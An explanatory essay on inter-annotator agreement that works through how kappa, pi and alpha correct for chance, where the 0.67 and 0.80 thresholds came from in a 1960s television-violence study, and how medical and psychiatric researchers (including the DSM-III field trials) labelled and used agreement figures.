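# How agreement between annotators became a test of dataset quality

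## How agreement is measured and what a threshold does

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same material independently give it the same labels. Researchers measure it when their data consist of human judgements, such as whether a television scene is violent, which illness a patient has, whether a comment is hateful, or which of two answers from an AI assistant is better. Annotators are called coders in the study of media content, raters in medicine and labellers in work on AI assistants. Usually two or more annotators label a common sample, and the researchers compute a number from their answers and compare it with a fixed value, such as 0.67 or 0.80. If the number is above that value, they treat the data as fit for use. The fixed value is called a threshold, and a rule that uses it to decide whether to keep, change or discard something is called a quality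 gate.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, note that labels based on human judgment may reflect either the quirks of whoever made them or properties of the material that other people could agree on. To find out which, researchers have different people repeat the labelling separately, using the same instructions. If the labels match, another annotator with those instructions would probably produce much the same data.

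Using agreement on part of a dataset to judge the rest saves a good deal of money. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that in language research several people typically label only a small part of a collection and one person labels each remaining item, so agreement on the small part has to serve as evidence that the other labels are reliable. For the same reason, the annotators need to work independently. If they discuss the hard cases and settle them by vote, their labels will match, but that match is no evidence of how a stranger would label the items from the written instructions alone.

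### Reliability and validity

Agreement of this kind is evidence of reliability, which is how consistently different annotators label the same data when they follow the same instructions. It does not guarantee validity, which is how well the labels capture what they are meant to capture. Artstein and Poesio remark that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Similarly, if two annotators label every sentence with a question mark as a request, they will agree perfectly about rhetorical questions and mislabel all of them.

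Researchers conventionally treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, because if annotators contradict each other, at least one is wrong or the categories do not suit the material. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, dispute that reliability is necessary. A text may contain too little information to settle its category, support several meanings at once, or fit two categories equally well. Annotators who disagree about such a text have recorded something true about it, and researchers who tighten the instructions until the disagreement disappears are, in the article's phrase, "buying reliability at the cost of validity".

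Baden and colleagues' argument excuses only disagreement that recurs, meaning that a second group of annotators would divide over the same text in a similar way. Accidental errors, such as misclicks, do not recur like that. A single agreement figure combines both kinds of disagreement, so a researcher who has only that figure cannot tell whether the annotators were careless or the text was ambiguous.

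### Correcting for chance

A small example from Artstein and Poesio is enough to derive the main measures. Two coders, A and B, sort 100 dialogue utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **A's total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders gave the same label to 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of those matches would have occurred by chance. Two people who pick labels at random, with each label equally likely, agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three. Raw agreement of 0.70 is therefore a weaker result with two categories than with three, and researchers cannot compare raw figures across studies.

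Three of the best-known coefficients remove chance agreement with the same formula:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is raw agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

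Ae is the difficult part because nobody observes it. A researcher has to assume how people would label by chance, and Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, stress that the resulting figure comes from a model of chance. All three coefficients assume that the two coders choose independently, so the probability that both pick a given category is the product of their separate probabilities. The coefficients differ in how they set those separate probabilities.

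| Coefficient | A coder labelling by chance would... | Ae | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | use every category equally often | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Scott's pi | follow the two coders' pooled proportions | 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.155 / 0.455 ≈ 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | follow his or her own proportions | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.348 |

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed S in 1954. Its weakness is that adding labels to the form raises S even if neither coder uses them. With a third label that goes unused, Ae falls to 1/3 and S rises to 0.55, although the coders' answers are unchanged. With nine unused labels, S would be 0.67.

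William Scott's pi, published in 1955, avoids this by taking the proportions from the coders' combined answers. The coders made 200 judgements, of which 70 were "statement", so the proportion for that label is 0.35. Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, calculates the proportions for each coder separately, so for "statement" it uses 30% for A and 40% for B.

The small gap between pi and kappa in this example reflects a real dispute. When two coders favour different categories, kappa's chance term falls, so kappa is higher than pi for the same raw agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a defect, because a consistent difference between coders is itself a sign of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio find a use for it. If an investor consults an optimistic analyst who mostly recommends buying and a pessimist who mostly recommends selling, the two will seldom agree, but a recommendation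 they share deserves more trust than one shared by two optimists. Kappa therefore suits questions about how far to trust particular labels. Pi is better for judging whether another annotator, working alone on the rest of the collection, would produce the same data.

The choice between kappa's and pi's models of chance seldom matters much in practice, except near a threshold. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, constructed a case in which two coders label 150 uses of the word "okay". They agree on 125, and in all 25 disagreements the same coder prefers the same label. Kappa is 0.672 and pi is 0.663, so a project with a cut-off of 0.67 would accept these data if it used kappa but reject them if it used pi.

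### Alpha and larger groups of annotators

Klaus Krippendorff introduced alpha in 1970. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement observed within items and De is the disagreement to expect if labels had no connection with items. In the example Do is 0.30. For De, imagine putting all 200 labels in a hat and drawing two without putting the first one back. The chance that they differ is (2 × 70 × 130) / (200 × 199), or about 0.457, and alpha comes to about 0.344. It lies close to pi because both pool the coders' labels, and the two converge as the sample grows. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates two-annotator alpha with Cohen's kappa, but Scott's pi is the coefficient it approaches.)

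Alpha adds little when two annotators assign plain categories. It is more useful with more annotators or missing ratings, because it can be calculated in both cases. Researchers can also count some disagreements as worse than others, so that on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates alpha for four observers' ratings of 12 items, with seven of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers on an evenly spaced scale.

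When labels are ranks or numbers, the researcher usually knows which distance measure to use. Artstein and Poesio warn that the choice is harder for other labels, such as sets of items, where several measures are defensible and each gives a different alpha. A threshold of 0.80 then has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the distance measure.

Joseph Fleiss introduced his own extension to larger groups in 1971. It counts the pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three annotators call an utterance a statement and the third calls it a request, one pair out of three agrees, and the item scores 0.33. Fleiss called the coefficient kappa, although it models chance in the same way as Scott's pi. Later writers copied the name, so "kappa" in a published paper can mean either Cohen's coefficient or a generalisation of pi.

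### When one label is rare

Suppose that 95% of the utterances in a collection are statements and 5% are requests, and that two coders label at random in those proportions. They will both say "statement" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the utterances and both say "request" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone. If a team reports 90% agreement on this collection, its coders agreed slightly less often than random labeling would.

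The same arithmetic can give a low kappa when raw agreement is high, a result many researchers find hard to accept. Di Eugenio and Glass compare two tables, each with 100 items and 90% raw agreement. In the first, the two labels are equally common and kappa is 0.80. In the second, the labels split 95 to 5 and kappa is about −0.05. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti had described this pattern as a paradox in 1990. Di Eugenio and Glass count it against kappa as a test of a labelling scheme, because they would like to conclude from both tables that the coders substantially agree.

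Artstein and Poesio reply that the low value is justified. Reliability requires an ability to tell categories apart, and when nearly everything belongs to one category, the only place to show that ability is the other one. They make the point algebraically. Let δ be the share of items that both coders put in the rare category, and let ε be half the share on which they disagree. If both coders use the rare label equally often, pi and kappa are equal, and

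kappa = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε))

When both quantities are small the second term nearly vanishes. The first is the proportion of one coder's rare labels that the other coder confirmed. So in skewed data kappa comes close to measuring agreement on the rare category. Take 100 utterances in which each coder marks five as requests:

| Requests both coders marked | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
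| 4 of 5 | 98% | 0.79 |
| 2 of 5 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 0 of 5 | 90% | −0.05 |

The bottom row shows Di Eugenio and Glass's second table. Each coder used the rare label five times, but never on the same item as the other. It is hard to call this substantial agreement, at least if the rare label matters.

The defence has limits, because a low kappa in skewed data does not mean that most of the labels are wrong. Artstein and Poesio calculate that with random labelling at 95 to 5, both coders would still choose the correct label on at least 85.7% of items. Kappa also becomes unstable when the rare category has few members. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) studies software that extracts legal reasoning from court decisions. The study's scores for the form of summaries matched exactly in 22 of 28 cases (78.6%) and never differed by more than a point, yet the six mismatches produced a kappa of −0.11.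 On another measure in the same study, where the counts were well spread, kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91.

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for each category, which would reveal the zero in the bottom row. Others prefer a different chance term. Gwet's AC1, from 2001, stays high in skewed data, but Menzner and Leidner observe that it can be positive even when annotators label independently at random. With their formula, the two random coders at 95 to 5 get an AC1 of about 0.90. Switching to AC1 because kappa looks unfairly low therefore risks giving random labels a high score too.

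Researchers still disagree about how to correct for chance agreement. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* describes a 2013 review in which Zhao, Liu and Deng found that all 22 measures they examined made unrealistic assumptions about how coders behave, alpha more than any other. It also reports Krippendorff's reply that most of the supposed paradoxes came from misleading language. Some researchers apply no correction. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of work on evaluating AI agents, counts five papers, 9% of its sample, that report only raw agreement. One reports 95.9% agreement on yes-or-no judgements of whether an agent completed a web task. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92 if half the tasks succeeded, but about 0.57 if 95% did.

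### What a threshold rejects

A coefficient above zero does not show that agreement is good enough. Cohen called that result trivial in 1960, because people who read the same instructions should agree far more than chance would predict. Researchers therefore adopt a higher cut-off, but they differ on where to set it. Content analysts settled on 0.67 and 0.80, medical researchers often use a more lenient scale of verbal labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as generally acceptable.

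The choice of threshold can by itself decide whether a dataset passes. Hayes and Krippendorff analysed five observers' ratings of how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76. By resampling the ratings, they estimated a probability of about 1% that the true value was below 0.70 and about 95% that it was below 0.80. The ratings would therefore very likely meet a threshold of 0.70 but miss one of 0.80. If the researchers had treated the four possible ratings as unordered categories, alpha would have been 0.48.

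Researchers can apply the threshold to a category, an item, an annotator or a whole dataset, and what happens after a failure depends on which they choose.

When agreement on a category is too low, Baden and colleagues say, researchers usually narrow the instructions until coders agree or abandon the variable as unreliable. They can also merge the category with a similar one. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, coders use three labels (statement, request, and "check", for a speaker confirming something) and reach a kappa of 0.80. Half of their 12 disagreements are between "request" and "check". Merging those two labels raises kappa to 0.88, although the coders' original labels are the same, and the data no longer distinguish requests from checks.

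An item fails when its annotators disagree about it. In the first example, discarding the 30 disputed utterances leaves 70 on which the coders agree completely, and kappa becomes 1. Requests also rise from 65% of all the labels to 71% of those that remain. If the disputed utterances were the difficult ones, the collection is now easier than the conversations it came from. Menzner and Leidner treat agreement on a single item as a diagnostic relative to the collection, not as a reliability estimate in its own right.

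A two-person table doesn't contain enough information to screen annotators. Coder A found 30 statements and coder B found 40, and either could be right. Researchers need more annotators or gold labels, which are the answers a project has recorded as correct. They can then retrain or drop whoever matches least. Dropping annotators this way removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones who understand a category differently from the majority. Suppose six of nine annotators read a set of comments one way and three read it another way. Half of all pairs of annotators agree. If the three are dropped, all the remaining pairs agree, even if the three had the better reading.

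The last possibility is that the whole dataset fails. Hayes and Krippendorff write that a reliability test can "affirm or deny the usability of one's data", and that respected journals typically require such evidence before they publish. If the makers of a dataset merge categories, discard items or replace annotators before they compute the coefficient, it describes only the data left after those changes.

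## Television violence and the 0.67 and 0.80 cut-offs

The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from a study of American television. In 1967 and 1968 a team based at the University of Pennsylvania measured how much violence the networks broadcast, for the US National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence. The team used content analysis, in which researchers define categories, coders apply them to texts or broadcasts, and the researchers count the results. Brouwer, Clark and colleagues (1969) published the findings in *The Television World of Violence*, with an appendix of more than 70 pages on the coding. Klaus Krippendorff, who introduced alpha a year later, was on the team.

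In his 1980 textbook on content analysis, Krippendorff traced both numbers to a reporting policy the team had adopted for that study. The team reported on variables with reliability above 0.8 and used those between 0.67 and 0.8 only for conclusions that Krippendorff called highly tentative and cautious. So 0.67 was originally the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Krippendorff suggested that other researchers might take the policy as a guideline.

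The commission's study grew into a yearly publication, the Violence Profile. Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Violence profile no. 11*, drew on 1,674 programmes broadcast between 1967 and 1979. They condensed the results into one number, the Violence Index:

index = %P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + %V + %K

%P is the percentage of programmes containing any violence, R/P is the number of violent episodes per programme and R/H is the number per hour. %V is the percentage of major characters who commit or suffer violence, and %K is the percentage involved in killing. The index fell from 183 in 1978 to 174 in 1979, but rose from 116 to 156 in the early evening "family hour". The researchers wrote that the yearly index had affected national policy on television programming, so what the coders recorded could influence that policy.

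### What counted as violence

Gerbner and colleagues defined violence as overt physical force, against oneself or someone else, that hurts or kills, or that compels a person to act on pain of being hurt or killed. An incident had to be credible, and its target had to be human or humanlike. Coders ignored idle threats, verbal abuse and gestures with no credible violent consequence. They recorded accidents, natural catastrophes and slapstick, such as a falling piano flattening a cartoon character.

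The researchers said they wanted to capture "commonly understood patterns of portrayal". They were studying what large audiences absorb over many years, not how a particular viewer might interpret a scene. They included comic violence because experiments suggested that people also learn from violence in fantasy and humour. They included accidents because scriptwriters choose the victims, and repeated choices of that kind teach viewers which sorts of people get hurt.

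These are good reasons for what the definition includes, but they do less to justify leaving out verbal abuse. The researchers held that television violence matters largely because it shows who is powerful and who is powerless, and verbal abuse shows that too. The main difference is that physical force is easier to recognise. The researchers did not describe the exclusion as a way to raise agreement, but they trained coders for three to four weeks to isolate "only clear, unambiguous, overt physical violence". Removing ambiguous cases from a category should make coders agree about it more often. The agreement figures that follow are for this narrower category, although the index was named after the broader one.

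### Training, double coding and the results

For each season's sample, the project recruited 12 to 16 coders and spent about four weeks instructing and testing them. After introductory sessions, the staff randomly assigned the coders to pairs. Each pair coded the same ten programmes, which the whole staff had coded earlier, and discussed its difficulties with a staff member. A computer then calculated agreement among the pairs, and the staff used the results to discuss the instructions again and sometimes revise them. Pairs that passed the testing went on to code the season's programmes.

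Two pairs coded every programme independently. The staff also calculated agreement for each pair, and if one pair looked unreliable, they discarded its coding and used the other pair's. This had happened only twice in the project's history.

During training, the team used the coefficients to identify confusing instructions and careless coders. Afterwards, it computed them on all the double-coded programmes to "determine the acceptability of information for analysis". If agreement was poor, the team would first try to fix the instructions or the training. As a last resort, it would drop the variable or dismiss the coders.

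Coding in pairs probably raised the figures. The two members of a pair viewed a programme together and returned a single joint coding, so they had settled their own disagreements before anyone measured agreement. The coefficient therefore measures agreement between pairs, and two people working alone would probably agree less. In a later paper, *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff warned that thorough but undocumented training also produces deceptively high agreement. Another team could reproduce the Violence Profile's data only if it also reproduced the four weeks of coaching.

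The 1980 report printed coefficients for 15 items. This table gives 13 of them, for programmes from 1969 to 1976, sorted by the 1969 policy.

| Range | Item | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Sex of character | 0.930 |
| | Race of character | 0.888 |
| | Comic or serious tone | 0.831 |
| 0.67 to 0.80 | Seriousness of violence | 0.781 |
| | Number of violent actions | 0.746 |
| | Nationality of character | 0.728 |
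| | Place of major action | 0.717 |
| | "Good" or "bad" character | 0.694 |
| | Date of major action | 0.686 |
| | Character is a victim of violence | 0.673 |
| Below 0.67 | Social age of character | 0.640 |
| | Setting of major action | 0.574 |
| | Socio-economic status | 0.567 |

The other two items also fall in the middle range, so only three of the 15 are above 0.80, and none of those three concerns violence. Agreement on the number of violent actions rose to 0.860 in 1977, but agreement on place of action fell to 0.638 and on socio-economic status to 0.525. Gerbner and colleagues described the components of the index as highly reliable, with coefficients from 0.65 to 0.86. Under the 1969 policy, coefficients in most of that range would have supported only tentative conclusions, and those at the bottom would have supported none.

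Two of the report's highlights rely on weak items. The finding that lower-class women were especially likely to be victims depends on sorting characters by socio-economic status, the least reliable item on the list. The finding that only old men and "bad" women hurt others more often than they were hurt relies on social age, at 0.640, and moral type, at 0.694. Both findings may be true, but the coefficients that were supposed to decide which information was acceptable did not keep the weak items out of the headline results. Readers could still see which results to distrust, because the authors printed the low figures alongside the high ones.

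The report also gives a statistic with a confusingly similar name, Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the parts of an index rise and fall together. It cites a value of 0.89 for prime-time programmes in reply to critics who had complained that its index added together unrelated things. That figure answers their complaint but doesn't measure agreement between coders, because the components could rise and fall together from year to year even if coders disagreed about individual scenes.

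### Why Krippendorff wanted a minimum

Krippendorff argued in 1980 that erratic coding of either of two variables blurs the association between them, for example between a character's social class and the risk of being attacked. Carletta (1996) summarised his claim in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, the article that brought the two cut-offs into language research, writing that it is often impossible to find an association between two variables when both have a reliability below about 0.7.

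A formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 shows the size of the effect:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

It assumes that the errors are random and that errors in one variable are unrelated to errors in the other. Reliability here means the share of a variable's variation that is not error, which alpha approximates for numerical ratings. The table below uses two variables whose true correlation is 0.50. Its last column gives the approximate number of items a researcher must code to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

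| Reliability of both variables | Expected correlation | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 47 |
| 0.67 | 0.34 | 68 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 123 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 347 |

The argument supports some minimum level of agreement, because below a certain point a study of ordinary size will miss associations that exist. It does not support 0.67 or 0.80 in particular, because the expected correlation falls smoothly as agreement falls, and a researcher with enough material can make up for poor coding. A researcher with 60 television programmes would struggle to detect this association at 0.67, while the Violence Profile, with 1,674, could have detected it at 0.30. The cut-offs were a judgement about how much coding error to tolerate in one research programme.

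Low reliability can create findings as well as hide them. If coding errors are random, the formula implies that an association found in unreliable data is real and probably stronger than it looks. But coders can also differ systematically. Suppose that two traits are unrelated, that coder A finds each of them in 80% of programmes, and that coder B finds each in 20%. If each codes half of the programmes and the researcher merges the results, the two traits will show a correlation of 0.36, entirely because of the difference between the coders. This seems a stronger reason for a minimum level of reliability than the one Krippendorff gave.

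Krippendorff cautioned, and Carletta repeated, that the level of agreement required depends entirely on what the researcher intends to do with the coding, so quoting 0.67 without naming a purpose leaves out his condition. A researcher might accept more error in a rough count of violent episodes than in a comparison between small groups of characters.

Krippendorff (2004) was stricter in the second edition of his textbook, *Content Analysis*, where he treated 0.800 as the least he would accept for serious purposes and remarked that even this was a rather low standard. He noted in the preface that researchers had been using the first edition to justify and criticise findings for 23 years, in several languages. Many of them had learned the more lenient version. The 2019 edition still kept the lower cut-off. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for ATLAS.ti's text-coding software, summarises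 that edition's advice as rejecting anything below 0.667, regarding 0.800 as reliable in most cases, and being stricter if someone's life could depend on the result.

Some explanations of these coefficients are unsound. ATLAS.ti compares an alpha of 0.5 to tossing a coin, but two coders who toss coins get an alpha of about 0. Gerbner and colleagues wrote that a coefficient of 0.50 means performance 50% above chance. That is right only if chance agreement is 50%, which makes raw agreement 75%. If chance agreement is 90%, the same coefficient corresponds to raw agreement of 95%, only about 6% above chance.

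Researchers in software engineering later treated the lower cut-off as a warning, much as the 1969 team had. In *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), two coders reached 0.67 on the main groups of categories, just above the cut-off of 0.667. The researchers concluded that the boundaries between the groups were blurred and rewrote the definitions, after which agreement rose to 0.905. It could have risen because the new definitions were clearer or because they left out the awkward material, and only a comparison of the two sets of definitions would show which.

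### How often researchers reported agreement

Leading journals have published content analyses that report no reliability check, although Hayes and Krippendorff remarked that respected journals typically require evidence of reliability. Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses*, examined 581 content analyses published in three leading communication journals between 1985 and 2010. They found no reliability check in 140 of them (24%). Of the 441 that had one, 215 used a coefficient that corrects for chance, and 117 gave coefficients for every variable.

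The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 apply to the chance-corrected coefficient for each variable. Of all 581 articles, 37% reported such a coefficient for at least one variable, and 20% reported one for every variable. Practice improved unevenly over the period. Lovejoy and colleagues found that articles increasingly reported how many items the reliability test covered, but explanations of how researchers chose those items did not improve. In *Communication Monographs*, one of the three journals, the use of chance-corrected coefficients rose until the late 1990s and then fell almost to its starting level.

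Many articles gave a single average for all their variables, which can conceal unreliable ones. The Violence Profile's 15 coefficients for 1969 to 1976 have a mean of 0.73, above the 0.67 cut-off, although three of them fall below it. Easy items such as a character's sex raise the mean, but researchers are usually interested in the difficult ones. Lovejoy and colleagues recommend publishing a coefficient for every variable, including those too unreliable to use, so that other researchers can see which measures need work.

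An earlier survey, *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002), coded 200 content analyses from 1994 to 1998 and found some report of reliability in 137 of them (69%). Of those 137, 3% named Krippendorff's alpha, 7% Cohen's kappa and 10% Scott's pi, and most did not say which measure they had used. The minimum reliability researchers said they would accept averaged 0.75, and the lowest reported was 0.40. Three-quarters of the 137 did not explain how they had resolved disagreements between coders, so readers could not tell whose judgement was used in the data.

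Lombard and colleagues also had to test their own coding. They counted a variable as reliable if alpha was at least 0.70 or, failing that, if raw agreement was at least 90%. The second criterion favours rare categories, where raw agreement is high by chance. One variable recorded whether an article had used only the term "simple agreement" for its reliability measure, and just two articles had. Raw agreement was 97% and alpha was −0.006, so the variable passed even though agreement was at chance level. The same table gives a Scott's pi of 0.65 for that variable. With two coders, pi and alpha should be nearly identical, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Lombard and colleagues had calculated them with trial versions of two different programs, and they complained that good tools were hard to find.

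Their guidelines for other researchers accept a coefficient of 0.90 nearly always, 0.80 in most situations and 0.70 in some exploratory work. They allow lower levels for "conservative" measures such as pi, kappa and alpha. Krippendorff replied in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) that their discussion revealed many misconceptions about how these measures behave, and he made his own recommendations. Under the allowance for conservative measures, a variable with an alpha of 0.70 can support an exploratory study's findings, but it falls below the 0.800 that Krippendorff had by then set as the minimum for serious work.

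## Medical diagnosis and the scale from "slight" to "almost perfect"

Medical researchers often describe kappa values in words, and researchers who build language datasets later borrowed the same words. The best-known set comes from the biostatisticians Landis and Koch (1977). *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* presented general methods for studying agreement between observers and applied them to old diagnoses of multiple sclerosis.

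The diagnoses came from a 1953 study of patients in Winnipeg and New Orleans. A neurologist in each city had examined the local patients. Each then reviewed his records without seeing his earlier conclusions and sorted the patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. Each neurologist then sorted the other's patients from their records. The results for the Winnipeg patients were as follows.

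| New Orleans neurologist | Winnipeg neurologist: certain | Probable | Possible | Doubtful or no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | 38 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| **Probable** | 33 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| **Possible** | 10 | 14 | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| **Doubtful or no** | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| **Total** | 84 | 37 | 11 | 17 | 149 |

The neurologists chose the same class for 38 + 11 + 5 + 10 = 64 of the 149 patients, so raw agreement is 0.43. Chance agreement comes from their totals:

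(44 × 84 + 47 × 37 + 35 × 11 + 23 × 17) / 149² ≈ 0.28

Kappa is therefore (0.43 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.21. In New Orleans they agreed on 33 of 69 patients, a raw agreement of 0.48. Chance agreement is 0.26, so kappa is about 0.30.

Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for results like these, so they gave each range of kappa a label.

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81–1.00 |
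| Substantial | 0.61–0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41–0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21–0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00–0.20 |
| Poor | Below zero |

Agreement is "fair" for both groups of patients, although the Winnipeg figure, 0.208, falls in that range only when rounded to 0.21. Landis and Koch gave no argument for the boundaries they chose. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing this one example.

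The rest of Landis and Koch's analysis is more informative than the labels. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the Winnipeg patients certain cases and his colleague called only 44 certain, so much of the disagreement was systematic. Landis and Koch also recalculated kappa, counting some disagreements as agreement. If "certain" and "probable" count as the same answer, kappa for Winnipeg rises from 0.21 to 0.33. If any two neighbouring classes count as the same, the neurologists agree on 128 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, and kappa reaches 0.60 there and 0.79 in New Orleans. The label then changes from "fair" to "moderate" for Winnipeg and "substantial" for New Orleans. Landis and Koch concluded that the two men were not applying clearly distinct diagnostic criteria.

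A label also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. From the variances that Landis and Koch report, the 95% confidence interval for the New Orleans kappa runs from about 0.14 to 0.45, which spans "slight", "fair" and "moderate". AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a handbook chapter, recommends assigning a label only if there is at least a 95% probability that the true value is at that level or higher. Under that rule, both groups drop to "slight". The chapter also reports simulations in which randomly generated ratings sometimes received the label "excellent" because the samples were small.

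### The same kappa on different scales

Several other writers published their own scales. Joseph Fleiss included one in a 1981 statistics textbook, and Douglas Altman adapted Landis and Koch's in 1991. Domenic Cicchetti, who had helped describe the paradox of low kappas in skewed data, proposed another in 1994 for psychological tests. Mary McHugh published a stricter one in 2012 because she thought the older wording was too lenient for health research. The table applies each scale to a kappa of 0.65.

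| Scale | Range that includes 0.65 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, 1977 | 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| Fleiss, 1981 | 0.40–0.75 | Fair to good |
| Altman, 1991 | 0.61–0.80 | Good |
| Cicchetti, 1994 | 0.60–0.74 | Good |
| McHugh, 2012 | 0.60–0.79 | Moderate |
| Television violence policy, 1969 | Below 0.67 | Too low even for tentative conclusions |

The medical scales all give 0.65 a label that sounds at least passable, but the 1969 team would not have used a variable with that score. This is partly because the television policy was a rule about what to do with data, while the medical scales only describe a number. An author who writes "substantial agreement" has not said what the data are fit for, but many readers will assume the data passed a test.

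Bland (2015), in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, says that good agreement depends on how doctors will use the assessment, and that such scales help little with its clinical meaning. He also derives how kappa varies with the frequency of a condition. Suppose that two doctors each judge a patient correctly with probability q, whether or not the patient is ill, and that a proportion p of patients are ill. Then

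kappa = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

For doctors who are right 90% of the time, the formula gives these values.

| Patients who have the condition | Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | Substantial |
| 20% | 0.53 | Moderate |
| 10% | 0.39 | Fair |
| 5% | 0.25 | Fair |
| 1% | 0.07 | Slight |

The doctors are equally skilled in every row. A researcher can therefore get a better label on the scale by recruiting more patients with a rare condition than an ordinary clinic would see. For the same reason, a low kappa for a rare condition does not by itself show that doctors are bad at recognising it. Both points came up when psychiatrists argued over how much agreement to demand.

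### Psychiatry's reliability problem

Psychiatrists had been studying diagnostic agreement for decades before they had a standard way to report it. For *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients. The pairs gave the same specific diagnosis in 54% of cases, and in 81% of the cases where both were certain. Beck and colleagues noted that 54% was better than comparable studies had found, but it was hard to tell from a raw percentage whether the agreement was good.

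In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) calculated kappa for 18 diagnostic categories from the results of six studies. The values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.52. They judged reliability "only satisfactory" for three categories (mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism), no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest.

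Spitzer and Fleiss relied on their own judgment in choosing those words. Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, compared the verdicts with the kappas behind them and found that the ranges overlapped, so that a kappa of 0.60 could belong to a category rated satisfactory, fair or poor. Spitzer and Fleiss could equally have stressed that psychiatrists did better than chance in every category of every study. Rachel Cooper (2014), in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, puts their threshold for a satisfactory result at about 0.7 and points out that they cited no source for it. They had no convention to follow, because kappa was new to psychiatry.

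Their verdict mattered because Robert Spitzer was about to lead a rewriting of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's standard manual for diagnosing patients. The second edition, DSM-II (1968), described disorders briefly, and some descriptions assumed a theory of what caused the illness. For example, it described depressive neurosis as an excessive reaction to an internal conflict or to an event such as a loss. Two psychiatrists could easily disagree about whether a patient had an internal conflict.

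DSM-III (1980) replaced these descriptions with checklists. Raising agreement was one of the main reasons for the change. To diagnose a major depressive episode, a clinician had to find low mood or loss of interest, together with at least four of eight listed symptoms, such as poor sleep or loss of energy, nearly every day for two weeks. In *The Selling of DSM* (1992), Kirk and Kutchins distinguish disagreement over how to classify what clinicians learn from disagreement over the information itself, since a patient may tell two interviewers different things. Checklists mainly reduce disagreement over classification. To reduce the other kind, researchers also developed structured interviews, in which every clinician asks the same questions.

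### The DSM-III field trials

Spitzer's team tested the new criteria in field trials before publication. They invited clinicians around the country to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported on the first 281 adults.

| Type of diagnosis | Both clinicians at one interview | Separate interviews |
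|---|---|---|
| Main clinical disorders | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Personality and developmental disorders | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Agreement was higher when the clinicians shared an interview, probably because they heard the same answers. The figures for separate interviews are a better guide to what happens when a patient sees a second doctor. The team regarded a kappa above 0.7 as good agreement, and neither of those figures is that high. The published manual nevertheless described reliability for most classes of adult diagnosis as "quite good" and generally higher than with earlier editions.

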